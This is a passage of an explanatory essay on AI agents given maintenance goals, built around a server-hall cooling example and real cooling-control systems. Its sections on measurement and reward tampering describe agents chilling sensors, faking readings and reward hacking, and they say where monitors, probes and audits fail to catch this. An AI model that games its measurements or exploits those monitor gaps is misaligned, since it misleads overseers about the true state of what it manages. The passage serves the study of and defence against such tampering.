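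Suppose the agent inspects the hall in the morning and receives its instructions in the afternoon. If the only possible instruction is to keep the air temperature in range, the agent can forget almost everything except what affects the temperature. It has to remember far more if the operator might ask it to move any customer, find any fault or shut down any machine.

Richens and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They consider agents that pursue sequences of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, and succeed nearly as often as the best possible agent would. They prove that anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can use its choices to reconstruct a world model, by which they mean an approximation of the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist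 Agents* (2026) notes that people also use the term more loosely, for video generators and learned simulators.

The method resembles offering the agent bets. Suppose the spare unit starts on 90 percent of attempts. An experimenter gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can press button A first, and then the unit must start on at most *k* of the next 100 attempts, or it can press button B first, and then the unit must start on more than *k*. A competent agent will choose B when *k* is low and switch to A when *k* reaches about 90. The experimenter can read the probability from the switching point, even if the agent has never stated it.

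If *P* is the true probability, *n* the largest number of subgoals and δ the agent's maximum failure rate relative to the best possible agent, the error of the estimate is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For *P* = 0.9 and *n* = 101, this is about 0.04 for a perfect agent and 0.06 for one that succeeds half as often. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, but the average error of the reconstructed model was still low and fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

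By contrast, they prove that an optimal agent needs no world model if it cares only about the immediate result of its next action. The original theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions and shows that a smaller set of goals is enough.

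None of this implies that a cooling agent must understand the world. "Stay in range for the next 100 steps" fits the theorem's format as a sequence of 100 subgoals, but the proof requires competence at a family of either-or goals, which an agent that is good only at upkeep may lack. The theorem also doesn't show that an agent uses the model for planning, only that its behaviour contains the information.

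Adapting to new conditions requires knowledge of causes. Suppose a program flags faulty servers by their temperature. Faults might cause heat or heat might cause faults, and the program's records could fit either explanation. If the operator moves the servers to a warmer hall, the higher readings indicate new faults only if heat causes faults. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that performs well under a large enough set of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model.

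Their proof covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment it is judged on. It applies to the program that flags faults but not to an agent that must keep a hall cool whatever happens, because that agent changes the air temperature.

### Cybernetics for language-model agents

Wang and colleagues propose basing the design of language-model agents on cybernetics. Their position paper turns six cybernetic ideas into design principles and applies them to coding, computer use and automated research. It reports no experiments, so its value lies in its diagnoses and recommendations.

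The advice on feedback is the most convincing. Agents sometimes receive an error message and carry on with the old plan anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that the surrounding program should reject further code edits until the agent has produced a diagnosis of the failed test. They also recommend repeating the original task every 20 to 50 steps, with a list of what is finished and what is still failing, so that the agent doesn't lose track of its goal in a long record of intermediate work. A developer could test both suggestions fairly easily.

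Their use of requisite variety is weaker. They state the law without Ashby's condition and conclude that an agent's outputs and internal states must each have at least as much variety as its environment. The doorstop is a counterexample. It holds the door with a single state because most of the variety in its environment does not affect the door.

Counting possible outputs also helps little with language models. A model that chooses each of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 1,560 bits of output variety, far more than the hall's eight heat loads require, but none of those texts will start a cooling unit that the agent can't access. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that can only click and type fails at drag-and-drop because it lacks that action, however many others it has.

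For agents that type commands into a computer, Wang and colleagues count levels of permission, up to full administrative control, as part of variety. They warn that an agent without the commands it needs may resort to dangerous workarounds. This creates the same pressure towards wider powers as in the server hall. They respond by restricting how the agent uses those powers. The agent may read freely, make reversible changes if it is confident enough, and take destructive actions only with a person's approval.

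Wang and colleagues also change Ashby's idea of ultrastability. When Ashby's homeostat strayed too far, it changed its settings but kept the same limits. In their version, an agent that fails repeatedly can revise the limits themselves, so one that kept missing 27 °C might settle on 30 °C. The agent can instead refer the matter to a person, which seems the better default for a delegated maintenance goal, since the operator may know that the servers can't tolerate 30 °C.

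## When success is defined by a sensor reading

A regulator holds a sensor reading steady, but the reading is only evidence of the air's true temperature. Let *x* be the true temperature of the air entering the servers, and *y* the sensor's reading. Then *y* = *x* + *e*, where *e* is the sensor's error. The operator cares about *x*, but a program that scores the agent can only use *y*.

The simplest source of error is a badly placed sensor. A sensor beside a cold-air vent can read 24 °C while servers at the far end of the hall draw in air at 31 °C.

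A sensor can also drift. Suppose its reading falls a further 1 °C below the true temperature each year. A controller that keeps a running total of past errors will hold the reading at 22 °C, so the air will be at 26 °C after four years and 28 °C after six, while the log shows 22 °C throughout. A better controller holds the reading closer to 22 °C, so the error in the room's temperature more closely matches the sensor's error, in the opposite direction.

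In both cases the error does not depend on the agent. But if the agent can also affect the error, for instance because it directs the air from each vent or can write to the file that stores the readings, it can improve its score through *e* as well as through *x*. Measurement tampering means changing a reading without changing the quantity it was meant to measure.

### A cold sensor in a warm room

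Suppose the operator asks for a reading between 18 and 27 °C using as little energy as possible. The only sensor is in the first aisle, and the agent decides where the cold air goes.

| Setting | Reading | Rest of the hall | Cooling power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold air to every aisle | 26 °C | 26 °C | 40 kW |
| Most of it to the first aisle | 26 °C | 31 °C | 25 kW |
| All of it at the sensor | 24 °C | 38 °C | 8 kW |

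The last setting best satisfies the instruction. An agent can arrive at it without intending to deceive, and even without representing the sensor. A program would also find it by trying settings at random and keeping any that lowered the bill without pushing the reading out of range.

The cost goal also makes ordinary errors more harmful. If the sensor reads 2 °C low, an agent that only has to stay in range can aim for 22 °C and get 24 °C, which is still in range. An agent that saves money by running the hall at the upper limit will hold the reading at 27 °C while the air is actually at 29 °C. AI systems that run real cooling plants also work to limits on sensor readings, so moving a thermometer in effect changes their instructions.

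### What a false reading is worth

One false report at the right moment is enough to make an agent drop an achievement goal it hasn't met. But the operator knows when that moment comes and can do a thorough check then, such as opening each customer's data on the new machine.

A maintenance goal depends on readings all year round, so a sensor has far more time to go wrong. One lasting change to the sensor would also put every later reading in range. But the deception would have to go unnoticed all year, and a technician with a thermometer could expose it on any day. Staying in range earns the highest score, so a false reading would only save effort for an agent that already manages this.

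With a maximization goal, a report of €2 million in sales scores higher than a report of €1 million, whether or not the sales took place. However much the AI actually sells, it could score higher by falsely reporting a larger figure.

Suppose tampering raises the agent's score by *G* if nobody notices and lowers it by *L* if somebody does, and the chance of discovery is *p*. Tampering then has a positive expected gain if

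$$(1-p)G > pL$$

With *p* = 0.2 and *L* = 1, tampering is worthwhile once *G* exceeds 0.25. An agent with a 90 percent chance of finishing the migration honestly can gain at most 0.1, so it has no reason to tamper. If that chance is only 10 percent, it can gain up to 0.9, which makes tampering worthwhile. A pass-or-fail goal is therefore safest when the agent can do the job. For sales, *G* has no upper limit, so no fixed penalty is always large enough to deter tampering, although absurd figures would attract attention and raise *p*. Energy cost falls in between, because a false meter reading can hide at most the whole bill.

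### Two paths to the same reward

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues work out when an agent has reason to interfere with its reward. They distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. They draw causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for rewards and circles for everything else.

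In their analysis, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise its observed reward. The agent can therefore have this goal only if the diagram has a path of arrows from a decision through the event to a reward. Such a path doesn't prove that the agent has the goal, because an arrow shows only that one thing can affect another.

The operator intends the vents to change the air throughout the server hall and so change the sensor reading, which determines the reward. But the vents can also change the reading by changing only the air within a few centimetres of the sensor. In a hypothetical example from Everitt and colleagues, a self-driving car discovers a fault in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving.

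They call this tampering with the input to the reward function, and treat changes to the program that computes the reward as a separate problem. One remedy for such changes is to have the agent judge its plans by the current version of the program, so that it gains nothing by rewriting it. That doesn't help with a cold sensor, because the unaltered program would still count the reading as a success.

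One proposed remedy for false inputs is to base the reward on the agent's own beliefs. An agent that has cooled only the sensor may still need an accurate estimate of the hall's temperature to predict what will happen next. If the reward depended on that estimate, cooling the sensor would earn nothing. This works only if the scoring program interprets the agent's internal states correctly and the agent sometimes receives evidence about the true state of the hall. An agent with a single sensor in the first aisle might not know that the rest of the hall is at 38 °C.

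### The vault and the camera

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (ELK), a report from the Alignment Research Center (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), is about reading a system's beliefs and uses sensor tampering as its main example. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* summarizes the set-up. A vault with automatic defences holds a diamond, and a camera films the diamond. One model, the predictor, receives the video and a plan for the defences and forecasts the next frames. Another, the planner, searches for plans for which the forecast still shows a diamond.

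One such plan is to put a screen with a picture of a diamond in front of the camera. The predictor must account for the screen to forecast the right image, but it outputs only the image. The problem is to train it to report the screen as well.

Training requires examples with correct answers, and people would normally get those answers by watching the video. On examples without tampering, "is the diamond there?" and "would a person watching think it is there?" have the same answer. A model that learned to answer the second question would do just as well in training but fail once the screen was in place. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to translate between an AI's model of the world and a person's.

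ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* reported that ARC could describe a failure for every training strategy it had thought of so far. ARC was looking for a method that works in the worst case, and acknowledged that such failures might never come up in practice. ARC's later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes finding out why the diamond normally appears on camera, then testing whether that explanation also covers a new case. In the hall, the normal explanation for a reading of 24 °C involves the air in every aisle. If a jet of cold air at the sensor produced the same reading, the explanation would be different.

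### The 2023 benchmarks

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), by Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, introduced four datasets for scoring methods of detecting tampering. Each example has a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer that the detector's developer doesn't see.

| Dataset | Text | Measurements | True question |
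|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short program that simulates a guard and a robber | Shine, hardness and a printed list of the vault's contents | Is the diamond still there? |
| Generated stories | A plan by an AI with a profit target | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and transaction records | Did the AI make the money? |
| Text properties | A passage with rules for revising it | Whether the revision contains positive emotions, predictions and film references | Does the passage meet the last rule's condition? |
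| Function correctness | A program with a description and test cases | The test results | Is the program correct? |

In the trusted part of each dataset, the measurements are always right. In the untrusted part, some examples pass every measurement even though the answer to the true question is no. The detector has to separate these fakes from genuine successes.

Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that work on the model's internal activations. One probe relied on the traces of failed tampering. For example, if a thief fakes one camera's recording but not the other's, the two recordings disagree. The researchers trained this probe to separate trusted examples from examples with conflicting measurements, hoping it would also recognize tampering that had falsified every measurement.

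The score, AUROC, is the chance that a detector ranks a random genuine success above a random fake. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the vault dataset, this probe scored 0.93, and another that looked for examples unlike the trusted ones scored 0.91. Exclusion fine-tuning, which retrains the model without some of the examples, scored 0.89. On the stories, the probe based on conflicting measurements was the best method but far from perfect. On function correctness, which is closest to real software work, no method came close to a probe trained on the true answers.

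The probe failed on a variant of the stories that stated whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. Roger and colleagues suspect that it had learned to predict whether evidence would be found rather than whether tampering had occurred. That would be ARC's difficulty on a small scale. The researchers also arranged the benchmarks' fakes themselves, so the benchmarks don't show what an AI would do to avoid detection.

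### Newer detectors and real agent records

Researchers have documented many cases of language models altering tests, timings or the programs that scored them, sometimes without being told to cheat. This is usually called reward hacking, a term that covers any way of satisfying an evaluation without doing the intended task. When models do this, including whether they misreport to earn more, is a separate question from how well a monitor catches it.

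*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) combined eleven public datasets and tested six language models as detectors on about 5,000 open-ended responses. The models had no special training and only read the records. Their AUROC ranged from 0.817 to 0.962. The four strongest models that covered all the data were 98 to 100 percent accurate on reward tampering, where a model changes the mechanism that computes its reward. But their overall accuracy was 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points lower on two datasets of longer work with tools than on the rest. Those two datasets differed from the others in length, task and labelling, so it isn't clear which difference caused the drop.

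Even a low rate of false alarms matters when tampering is rare. One of the best detectors flagged 2.2 percent of clean responses. At that rate, an operator who ran it on 10,000 jobs, 100 of which involved tampering, would get about 218 false alarms, more than twice the number of real cases.

Monitors catch far more exploits when they can read the agent's written reasoning. In *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a monitor with a 5 percent false-alarm rate caught 82 percent of exploits with the reasoning and 44 percent with only the actions and their results. But the reasoning may not stay informative. According to *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), monitors often missed reward hacking by models that had trained on a faulty reward.

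*Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) reports that a more capable monitor is better at telling reward hacking from honest failure. But on one of the tasks in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a stronger monitor caught no more hacks than a weaker one, because the models rarely wrote about the bias they were exploiting.

Some researchers look for the hidden knowledge directly. EleutherAI, a research group, trained models to answer accurately after the name "Alice" and by an unreliable rule after "Bob". A simple anomaly detector distinguished the two modes with an average AUROC of 0.95. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. They recovered the word both by prompting the model and by examining its internal activations,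 and they call the work a proof of concept.

Both experiments used behaviour that the researchers had planted, which can be fragile. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) cites a finding that further training on harmless, unrelated data can erase most of it. A method that works on a model with planted behaviour may not work on knowledge that a system acquired in ordinary training.

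### What each safeguard misses

The obvious first step is to add sensors. If each of three thermometers is wrong 1 percent of the time, independently, all three are wrong together only one time in a million. If they came from the same faulty batch or hang beside the same vent, they could all be wrong together close to 1 percent of the time. Different kinds of measurement are less likely to fail together. For example, if the servers give off 60 kW and the cooling removes only 30 kW, the air can't stay at 24 °C for long unless the heat escapes some other way, even if every thermometer reads 24 °C.

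Roger and colleagues consider multiple measurements essential to their approach, because a single yes-or-no reading can't be inconsistent. But an agent that can predict and reach every sensor could make them all agree. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes cases in which adding sensors or experiments would fail to expose tampering. Disagreement between sensors also doesn't show who tampered with them, which might have been an intruder rather than the agent.

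Keeping the agent away from the sensor removes some paths in the causal diagram. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a software version from Amazon. The program that runs the agent keeps a log to which the agent can't write directly, and no party may both propose an action and authorize it. An agent can edit certain build files, but a person has to approve the exact contents, and any later edit cancels the approval. The hall's operator could likewise put the sensors in locked cages and store their readings on a computer the agent can't access.

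A locked cage around a thermometer must still let air through, because the thermometer is useful only if the agent's cooling affects it. An agent that controls the vents can therefore still chill the sensor. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent has some reason to keep a sensor accurate if it also uses that sensor to make decisions. It has no such reason when the sensor is used only to score it, so those sensors need the strongest protection.

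A technician who visits at random times with a handheld thermometer can check the aisles that have no sensor. One visit would expose a permanently cold sensor in a warm hall. Brief overheating is harder to catch. If the hall is too hot 5 percent of the time, twelve random visits have a 46 percent chance of catching it, and sixty have a 95 percent chance. These figures assume that the agent can't see the technician's calendar and cool the hall beforehand.

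Audits of an agent's work are less reliable than a thermometer. When Redwood Research tested auditors on sabotaged research code, the best AI auditor scored an AUROC of 0.77 and people scored 0.68. NIST, a US government institute, has three AI models independently review each record of an agent's work and combines their scores (NIST, 2025). This reduces the effect of one model's mistake, but the three may share blind spots.

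Finally, the operator can wait for consequences that are hard to fake. An unusual number of server failures over the next six months might reveal a hot hall that every thermometer missed. But by then the servers have already failed, and the operator still has to work out whether heat or a bad batch of disks was the cause. Roger and colleagues expect that overseers will usually have to judge an AI's actions soon after they happen, perhaps within a week, so this kind of evidence will rarely arrive in time.

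Delayed checks suit achievement goals best. The operator can wait to accept the migration until every customer has worked on the new machines for a month, and the wait is the main drawback. A delayed check is less useful for a maintenance goal because the hall may overheat again the next day. For a maximization goal, it can reveal sales that customers later cancelled, but only if somebody waits to finalize the score until those sales can be subtracted.

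## AI that keeps plants and computer systems within limits

Google has used machine learning in its data centres since about 2014, and its cooling system is the best-known real counterpart to the server hall. In this case and the others below, the operators wanted the lowest energy use that kept temperatures and other readings within limits. This is constrained optimization, in which the maintenance goals are constraints on a minimization. We can therefore learn a good deal from these cases about how people design such constraints, but less about how an agent behaves when its only goal is to hold something steady.

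### Google's cooling, from advice to control

In the first stage, the AI only gave advice. Researchers from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained neural networks on records from thousands of sensors to predict a site's power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of its total energy use to the energy used by its computing equipment. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to keep the recommendations within operating limits. Evans and Gao (2016) reported in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* that the system cut the energy used for cooling at a live site by up to 40 percent.

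That figure covers only cooling. The same improvement reduced the site's PUE overhead, which is all the energy that doesn't go to computing equipment, by 15 percent. At a site with a PUE of 1.10, a cut of that size would lower the PUE to 1.085 and total energy use by about 1.4 percent.

By 2018 the system was controlling the cooling directly. According to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), the idea came from the data centre operators, who found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Gwern described this pressure, which arises when the people who approve and implement an AI's advice become the bottleneck.

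Every five minutes, the system reads the sensors, predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and chooses the one expected to use the least energy within the safety limits. Over nine months, the improvement grew from 12 percent to about 30 percent. The 30 percent figure measures energy per unit of cooling against the sites' own past performance, so it isn't a decline from the earlier 40 percent. It may also reflect other changes made in the meantime.

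Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. The AI discards any action it isn't confident about. It checks the rest against the operators' limits, and the data centre's local control system then checks the chosen action against its own limits. Monitoring continues after the action, and if the AI breaks a limit, the plant switches automatically to a neutral state. The operators can also end AI control at any time, and ordinary control rules then take over smoothly.

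The last of these matters more for maintenance than for a task that ends. Little happens if an operator stops an AI halfway through writing a report, but a server hall would soon overheat if its controller stopped. The operators can safely switch the AI off because something else is ready to run the cooling.

Google also limited the AI to a narrower operating range than the plant could have used, and accepted smaller savings as a result. Gamble and Gao planned to widen the range as the technology matured. A good record in the narrow range would be only partial evidence of how the AI would perform in the wider one, where it would be choosing actions it hadn't been allowed to try before.

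### Two buildings, with the AI on alternate days

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed public account of such a system. DeepMind and Google worked with Trane, which supplies building management systems, to test an agent called BCOOLER on a university campus and at a site with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

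At each site the agent controlled a chiller plant, which cools the water that in turn cools the air in the buildings. It received 50 measurements every five minutes and controlled 12 settings, such as the target temperature of each chiller and the number of pumps in use. Leaving out the discounting of later rewards, its task was

$$\max_\pi \; E\left[\sum_t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad x \le a_t \le y \quad \text{and} \quad c(s_t, \dots, s_{T_c}) \le u$$

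Here π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and *r*ₜ is the negative of the energy the plant uses in one five-minute step. The first condition limits the agent's settings, *a*ₜ. The second limits a function *c* of the upcoming sensor readings, such as the highest temperature one sensor will record.

The two conditions offer different levels of protection. A program can guarantee that the agent stays within the 59 limits on actions. If no chiller may have a target above 52 °F (11 °C), the program never sends a higher one. The agent could only predict whether it would meet the 24 limits on readings, because readings depend on the weather, the equipment and the people in the building.

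To choose an action, the agent generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied the action limits. Ten neural networks then predicted the energy use and sensor readings that would follow from each combination. The agent added a safety margin that grew with the disagreement between the networks. For example, if the limit for a water temperature is 45 °F and the networks predict 44.6 °F on average, the agent keeps the combination when the standard deviation is 0.3 °F (a total of 44.9 °F) and discards it when the standard deviation is 0.6 °F (a total of 45.2 °F).

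From the remaining combinations, the agent usually picked the one with the lowest predicted energy use after a similar penalty for disagreement. About 5 percent of the time, it instead tried a promising combination with a less certain prediction, to learn from the result. These experiments had to pass the same filter.

Control returned to the plant's existing rules if no combination survived or if the agent broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount. DeepMind or Trane could also switch the agent off if they disliked its recommendations, and Trane then had to turn AI control back on by hand. The agent therefore had a reliable stopping rule, based on whether it could find a safe way to continue rather than on whether it had succeeded.

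To measure the savings, Luo and colleagues let the agent and the rules control each plant on alternate days for three months. They excluded the first two hours after every handover and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The agent used about 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent at the other. These figures are smaller than Google's, but the comparison is much stronger because both controllers ran the same equipment in the same season. The rules were also better than usual because they had been tuned when the buildings were prepared for the test.

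The agent saved least when the weather was hot and demand was high. Luo and colleagues suggest that equipment running near full capacity leaves the agent less room to find savings. The tests took place between the warm and cool seasons, so they provide less evidence about the conditions in which cooling a building is hardest.

The agent kept the readings within their limits most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller did. Both controllers sometimes broke the limits, partly because some limits turned out to be too tight. A small amount of violation was acceptable, but the researchers found it very hard to get the building managers to quantify how bad it was. An operator who wants to penalize an agent by λ for every hour out of range would have the same difficulty choosing λ. The researchers instead had the agent treat each limit as firm when making predictions, and adjusted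 the limits by hand when this caused trouble.

### Getting the limits right

The building managers could recognize a problem when they saw one, but they had never needed to list every possible problem in advance. Some of the limits they wrote for BCOOLER conflicted, which the team discovered when the agent had no actions left to choose from. Other limits were stricter than intended. They kept the agent from taking actions it would otherwise have chosen, even though the existing rules sometimes took those actions, so Trane and the researchers relaxed them.

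An excessive limit is fairly easy to notice, because it makes the agent stop or save less energy than it could. When a limit is missing, the agent keeps working and its energy figures may even improve, so the problem is harder to notice.

Water is a plausible example. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, reviewed 28 studies of methods for controlling data centres and found none that accounted for water use. They warn that a controller that minimizes only electricity could draw more water from an area that is already short of it. (They judged the studies by their abstracts, so they may have missed some that mention water only in the full text.)

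BCOOLER also confirms that an agent minimizing a cost will use up the margin inside a limit. Warmer water is generally cheaper to supply, and in some conditions the agent tried to keep the water in the main supply pipe as warm as its 45 °F limit allowed. A sensor inside one chiller read 2 °F higher than the pipe sensor, although the two should have roughly agreed. When the chiller was set to 45 °F, the pipe sensor therefore read 43 °F. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the pipe reading to exactly 45 °F.

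Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement, and it is one if the main sensor was right. But a 2 °F difference between the two sensors isn't enough to tell which is wrong. If the chiller's own sensor was right, the agent was supplying water at 47 °F while the main sensor showed it within the limit. The agent didn't tamper with either sensor. An agent that only had to keep the water below 45 °F could have stayed at 43 °F and been safe whichever sensor was right.

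The agent's narrow powers were probably as important as its limits. It could change 12 settings, each within a fixed range. It couldn't buy a generator, lock out a technician or negotiate with the power company, even if these might have helped. The team also used hand-written rules, rather than the agent, to choose how many chillers to run, because switching a chiller on or off has effects that last for hours and the agent's model predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

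The designers left any disturbance that those 12 settings couldn't correct for someone else to handle, and so avoided the pressure towards wider powers that follows from requisite variety. BCOOLER had no larger plans to choose from, so the good record of cooling systems is weak evidence against Bostrom's argument.

Google's own system may also differ from BCOOLER in how it works. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, counts BCOOLER as a field test of reinforcement learning but doesn't count Google's data centres. He thinks no public first-hand source establishes that they use reinforcement learning rather than predictive control, in which a program forecasts the results of possible actions and picks the best. Luo and colleagues describe their core algorithm as similar to Google's, so it remains unclear whether Google's system should be called reinforcement learning.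 The goals have the same structure either way, because both systems predict what will happen and choose the action that uses the least energy within the limits.

### Simulated savings and real ones

Live tests like these are rare. Of the 28 control studies that Ullah and colleagues reviewed, 18 used only simulations or replays of past data, two used a physical testbed or a field site, and three reported results from a working facility. One person classified the studies, and a different reading of a few abstracts would change these counts, but simulation would still be the most common method.

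Much of the recent work concerns liquid cooling, which removes heat from densely packed servers better than air does. In *LC-Opt*, Naug, Guillen and colleagues (2025) built a test environment from a digital twin, or detailed simulation, of the cooling system of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. They compared several learned controllers with rules based on an industry guideline, and measured how often groups of servers stayed between 20 and 40 °C.

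| Controller (simulated) | Time in range | Average cooling-tower power |
|---|---|---|
| Rules from the industry guideline | 76.9% | 237 kW |
| Learned server cooling, no control of individual valves | 64.9% | 218 kW |
| Learned server cooling, with control of individual valves | 77.1% | 217 kW |
| Best learned controller for servers and towers | 95.6% | 207 kW |

The controller in the second row uses 8 percent less power than the rules, but partly because it does the job worse. Another learned controller, trained with a different algorithm, cut tower power by 12 percent but kept the servers in range only 45 percent of the time. A claim about savings therefore means little without a figure for how well the controller maintained the required condition.

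The best controller improved both figures. Naug and colleagues attribute this largely to control of the individual valves, which let it send more coolant to the servers producing more heat. In every larger simulated plant where they applied it without retraining, it kept the servers in range more often than the rules did. It usually used less power too, though with 15 cabinets of servers it used 2 percent more.

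They also fine-tuned language models on the recorded decisions of a trained controller, then used the models to control cooling in the simulated plant. The best model kept the servers cooler and used less tower power than the controller it had learned from. The models could also explain their settings in words, which might help operators decide whether to trust them.

The explanations were less reliable than the control. In one example, a language model had to explain a trained controller's settings. It gave a reason for the higher coolant temperature and mentioned the social benefits of saving energy. A human expert found the reason correct but noted that the model hadn't explained why the controller divided the coolant between the three branches as it did.

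Another study used real data from Frontier but made no changes to the plant. In *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, Jadhav and Liu (2026) trained a model on ten-minute records from 2023 to predict how much power the cooling and other supporting equipment should need. They counted any power above the prediction as excess, which totaled about 85 MWh for the year. They then replayed the year with small changes, such as raising the supply temperature by up to 1.5 °C or reducing a coolant flow by at most 10 percent, and estimated that safe adjustments could recover up to 96 percent of the excess.

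Much of the reported 85 MWh excess could be ordinary prediction error. When tested, the model's predictions were off by 0.026 MW on average. If its errors were evenly balanced, half of that, 0.013 MW, would appear as power above the prediction. Over the roughly 8,300 hours in the records, this adds up to about 108 MWh, more than the reported excess. Only a change to the real plant would show how much of the excess is real waste. Even if all of it is, 85 MWh is less than 2 percent of what the supporting equipment used that year.

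A digital twin can also safeguard a live plant. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, describe a system that keeps a twin up to date with readings from the real data centre and stores learned controllers. Before a controller acts on the plant, the system tests it in the twin and an expert reviews the result. In case studies on a real data centre's cooling system, they report energy savings of up to 4.09 percent with no breach of the service agreement.

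Operators seem to want such reassurance. Zhang and colleagues cite industry surveys in which the share of respondents who trusted AI to make operating decisions fell from 76 percent in 2022 to 58 percent in 2024. However, the protection depends on the twin's accuracy. If the twin leaves out a failing pump or a misplaced sensor, a controller can pass the test and still overheat the hall.

### A written allowance for failure

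Keeping a website or database running is also a maintenance goal, and engineers often write down how much failure they will accept. A service-level objective is a target for some measure of a service over a period, such as 99.9 percent availability over 30 days. The error budget is the amount of failure the target allows. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so this service may be down for 43.2 of them. A target of 99 percent would allow 7.2 hours, and one of 99.99 percent only about four minutes.

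A team can use the budget to decide when to be careful. While minutes remain, engineers can release new features and replace old machines, even though this sometimes breaks things. Once they have used up the budget, they typically postpone risky changes and work on reliability. An agent could follow the same rule. It would have no reason to spend a lot of money raising availability from 99.95 to 99.99 percent, because 99.95 percent already meets the target.

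This is a pass-or-fail version of the score that counts the share of time in range. How well it works depends on the choice of period. Suppose the budget resets on the first of each month. An agent that has used 50 minutes by the tenth has already failed, and further outages that month don't change its result. An 86-minute outage could also meet both months' targets if 43 minutes fell at the end of one month and 43 at the start of the next.

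A rolling window, which always covers the last 30 days, avoids both problems because any outage counts for 30 days after it happens. An agent that has exceeded its allowed downtime still has a reason to repair the service quickly, since every extra minute of downtime can delay its return to the target.

Error budgets can also guide repairs. Suppose a fault makes one request in ten fail, and the team counts ten such minutes as one minute of downtime. The agent can restart the service, which takes it offline for two minutes. The restart is worthwhile if the fault would otherwise last more than 20 minutes. If the restart also has a 5 percent chance of taking the service down for another two hours, that adds six minutes of expected downtime, and the restart is worthwhile only if the fault would last more than 80 minutes.

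An average of eight minutes is well within the budget, but the bad outcome would use almost three months' worth in one afternoon. Since the budget alone doesn't rule out the restart, an operator who can't accept that risk has to limit the action itself, for instance by requiring a person's approval for any restart that might fail in this way.

The downtime budget also doesn't cover every kind of damage. An agent that deletes a customer's records but restores service in five minutes has used only five of its 43 minutes. An agent that has to minimize cost may also run close to the downtime limit, as BCOOLER did with its temperature limit. If it can save money by running fewer backup machines, it will tend to remove them until the expected downtime approaches 43 minutes a month, at which point one unexpected failure would make it miss the target.

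The two kinds of limit in BCOOLER's task suggest how to delegate such work to a language-model agent. An error budget is like a limit on readings, because the agent can only predict whether it will stay within it. The operator also needs limits that a program can guarantee, such as a list of the services the agent may restart, a rule that it restarts only one at a time, and no permission to delete data. Setting these limits is harder than it is for a chiller plant, because BCOOLER chose from 12 settings with known ranges, while an agent that types commands can do whatever its account permits. Few people could list every harmful command in advance, so it is safer to start from a short list of permitted ones.

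Handing back control is also harder. When BCOOLER ran out of safe actions, the old rules could take over the chiller plant from almost any state, because their job was the same every five minutes. An agent that stops halfway through repairing a database may leave it in a state that no standard procedure covers. The operator could require the agent to save a working copy before each change, so that a person or a simple program can restore it.

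## Algorithms told to maximize engagement, revenue or returns

The people who wrote the limits for the cooling systems also ran the buildings, so they would have had to deal with any overheating themselves. Social media feeds, pricing programs and trading programs likewise optimize a quantity that could always be better, but much of the harm they can do falls on people with no say in how these systems are limited, such as users, tenants and other investors.

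Each of these programs pursues its open-ended goal through a long series of small choices. A feed picks the next post to show, a pricing program picks a price, and a trading program decides what to buy or sell and how much. Maximization goals have no upper limit, so however long people stay on a platform, its feed would score higher if they stayed longer. But the programs' options and resources are limited. A feed can only select and order posts that already exist, a pricing program can only choose from its list of prices, and a trading program can spend no more than its firm's money and credit.

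As with the cooling plants, these programs are a weak test of Bostrom's argument because they can act only in narrow ways. But they can still have wide effects, since a large platform makes these small choices for millions of people every day.

### How a feed chooses the next post

In March 2023 Twitter, now called X, published the formula at the core of its feed. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan writes that no major platform had done this before. For each post, trained models predict the probability that a particular user will take each of several actions, such as liking it or replying to it. The program multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

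$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{action}_i)$$

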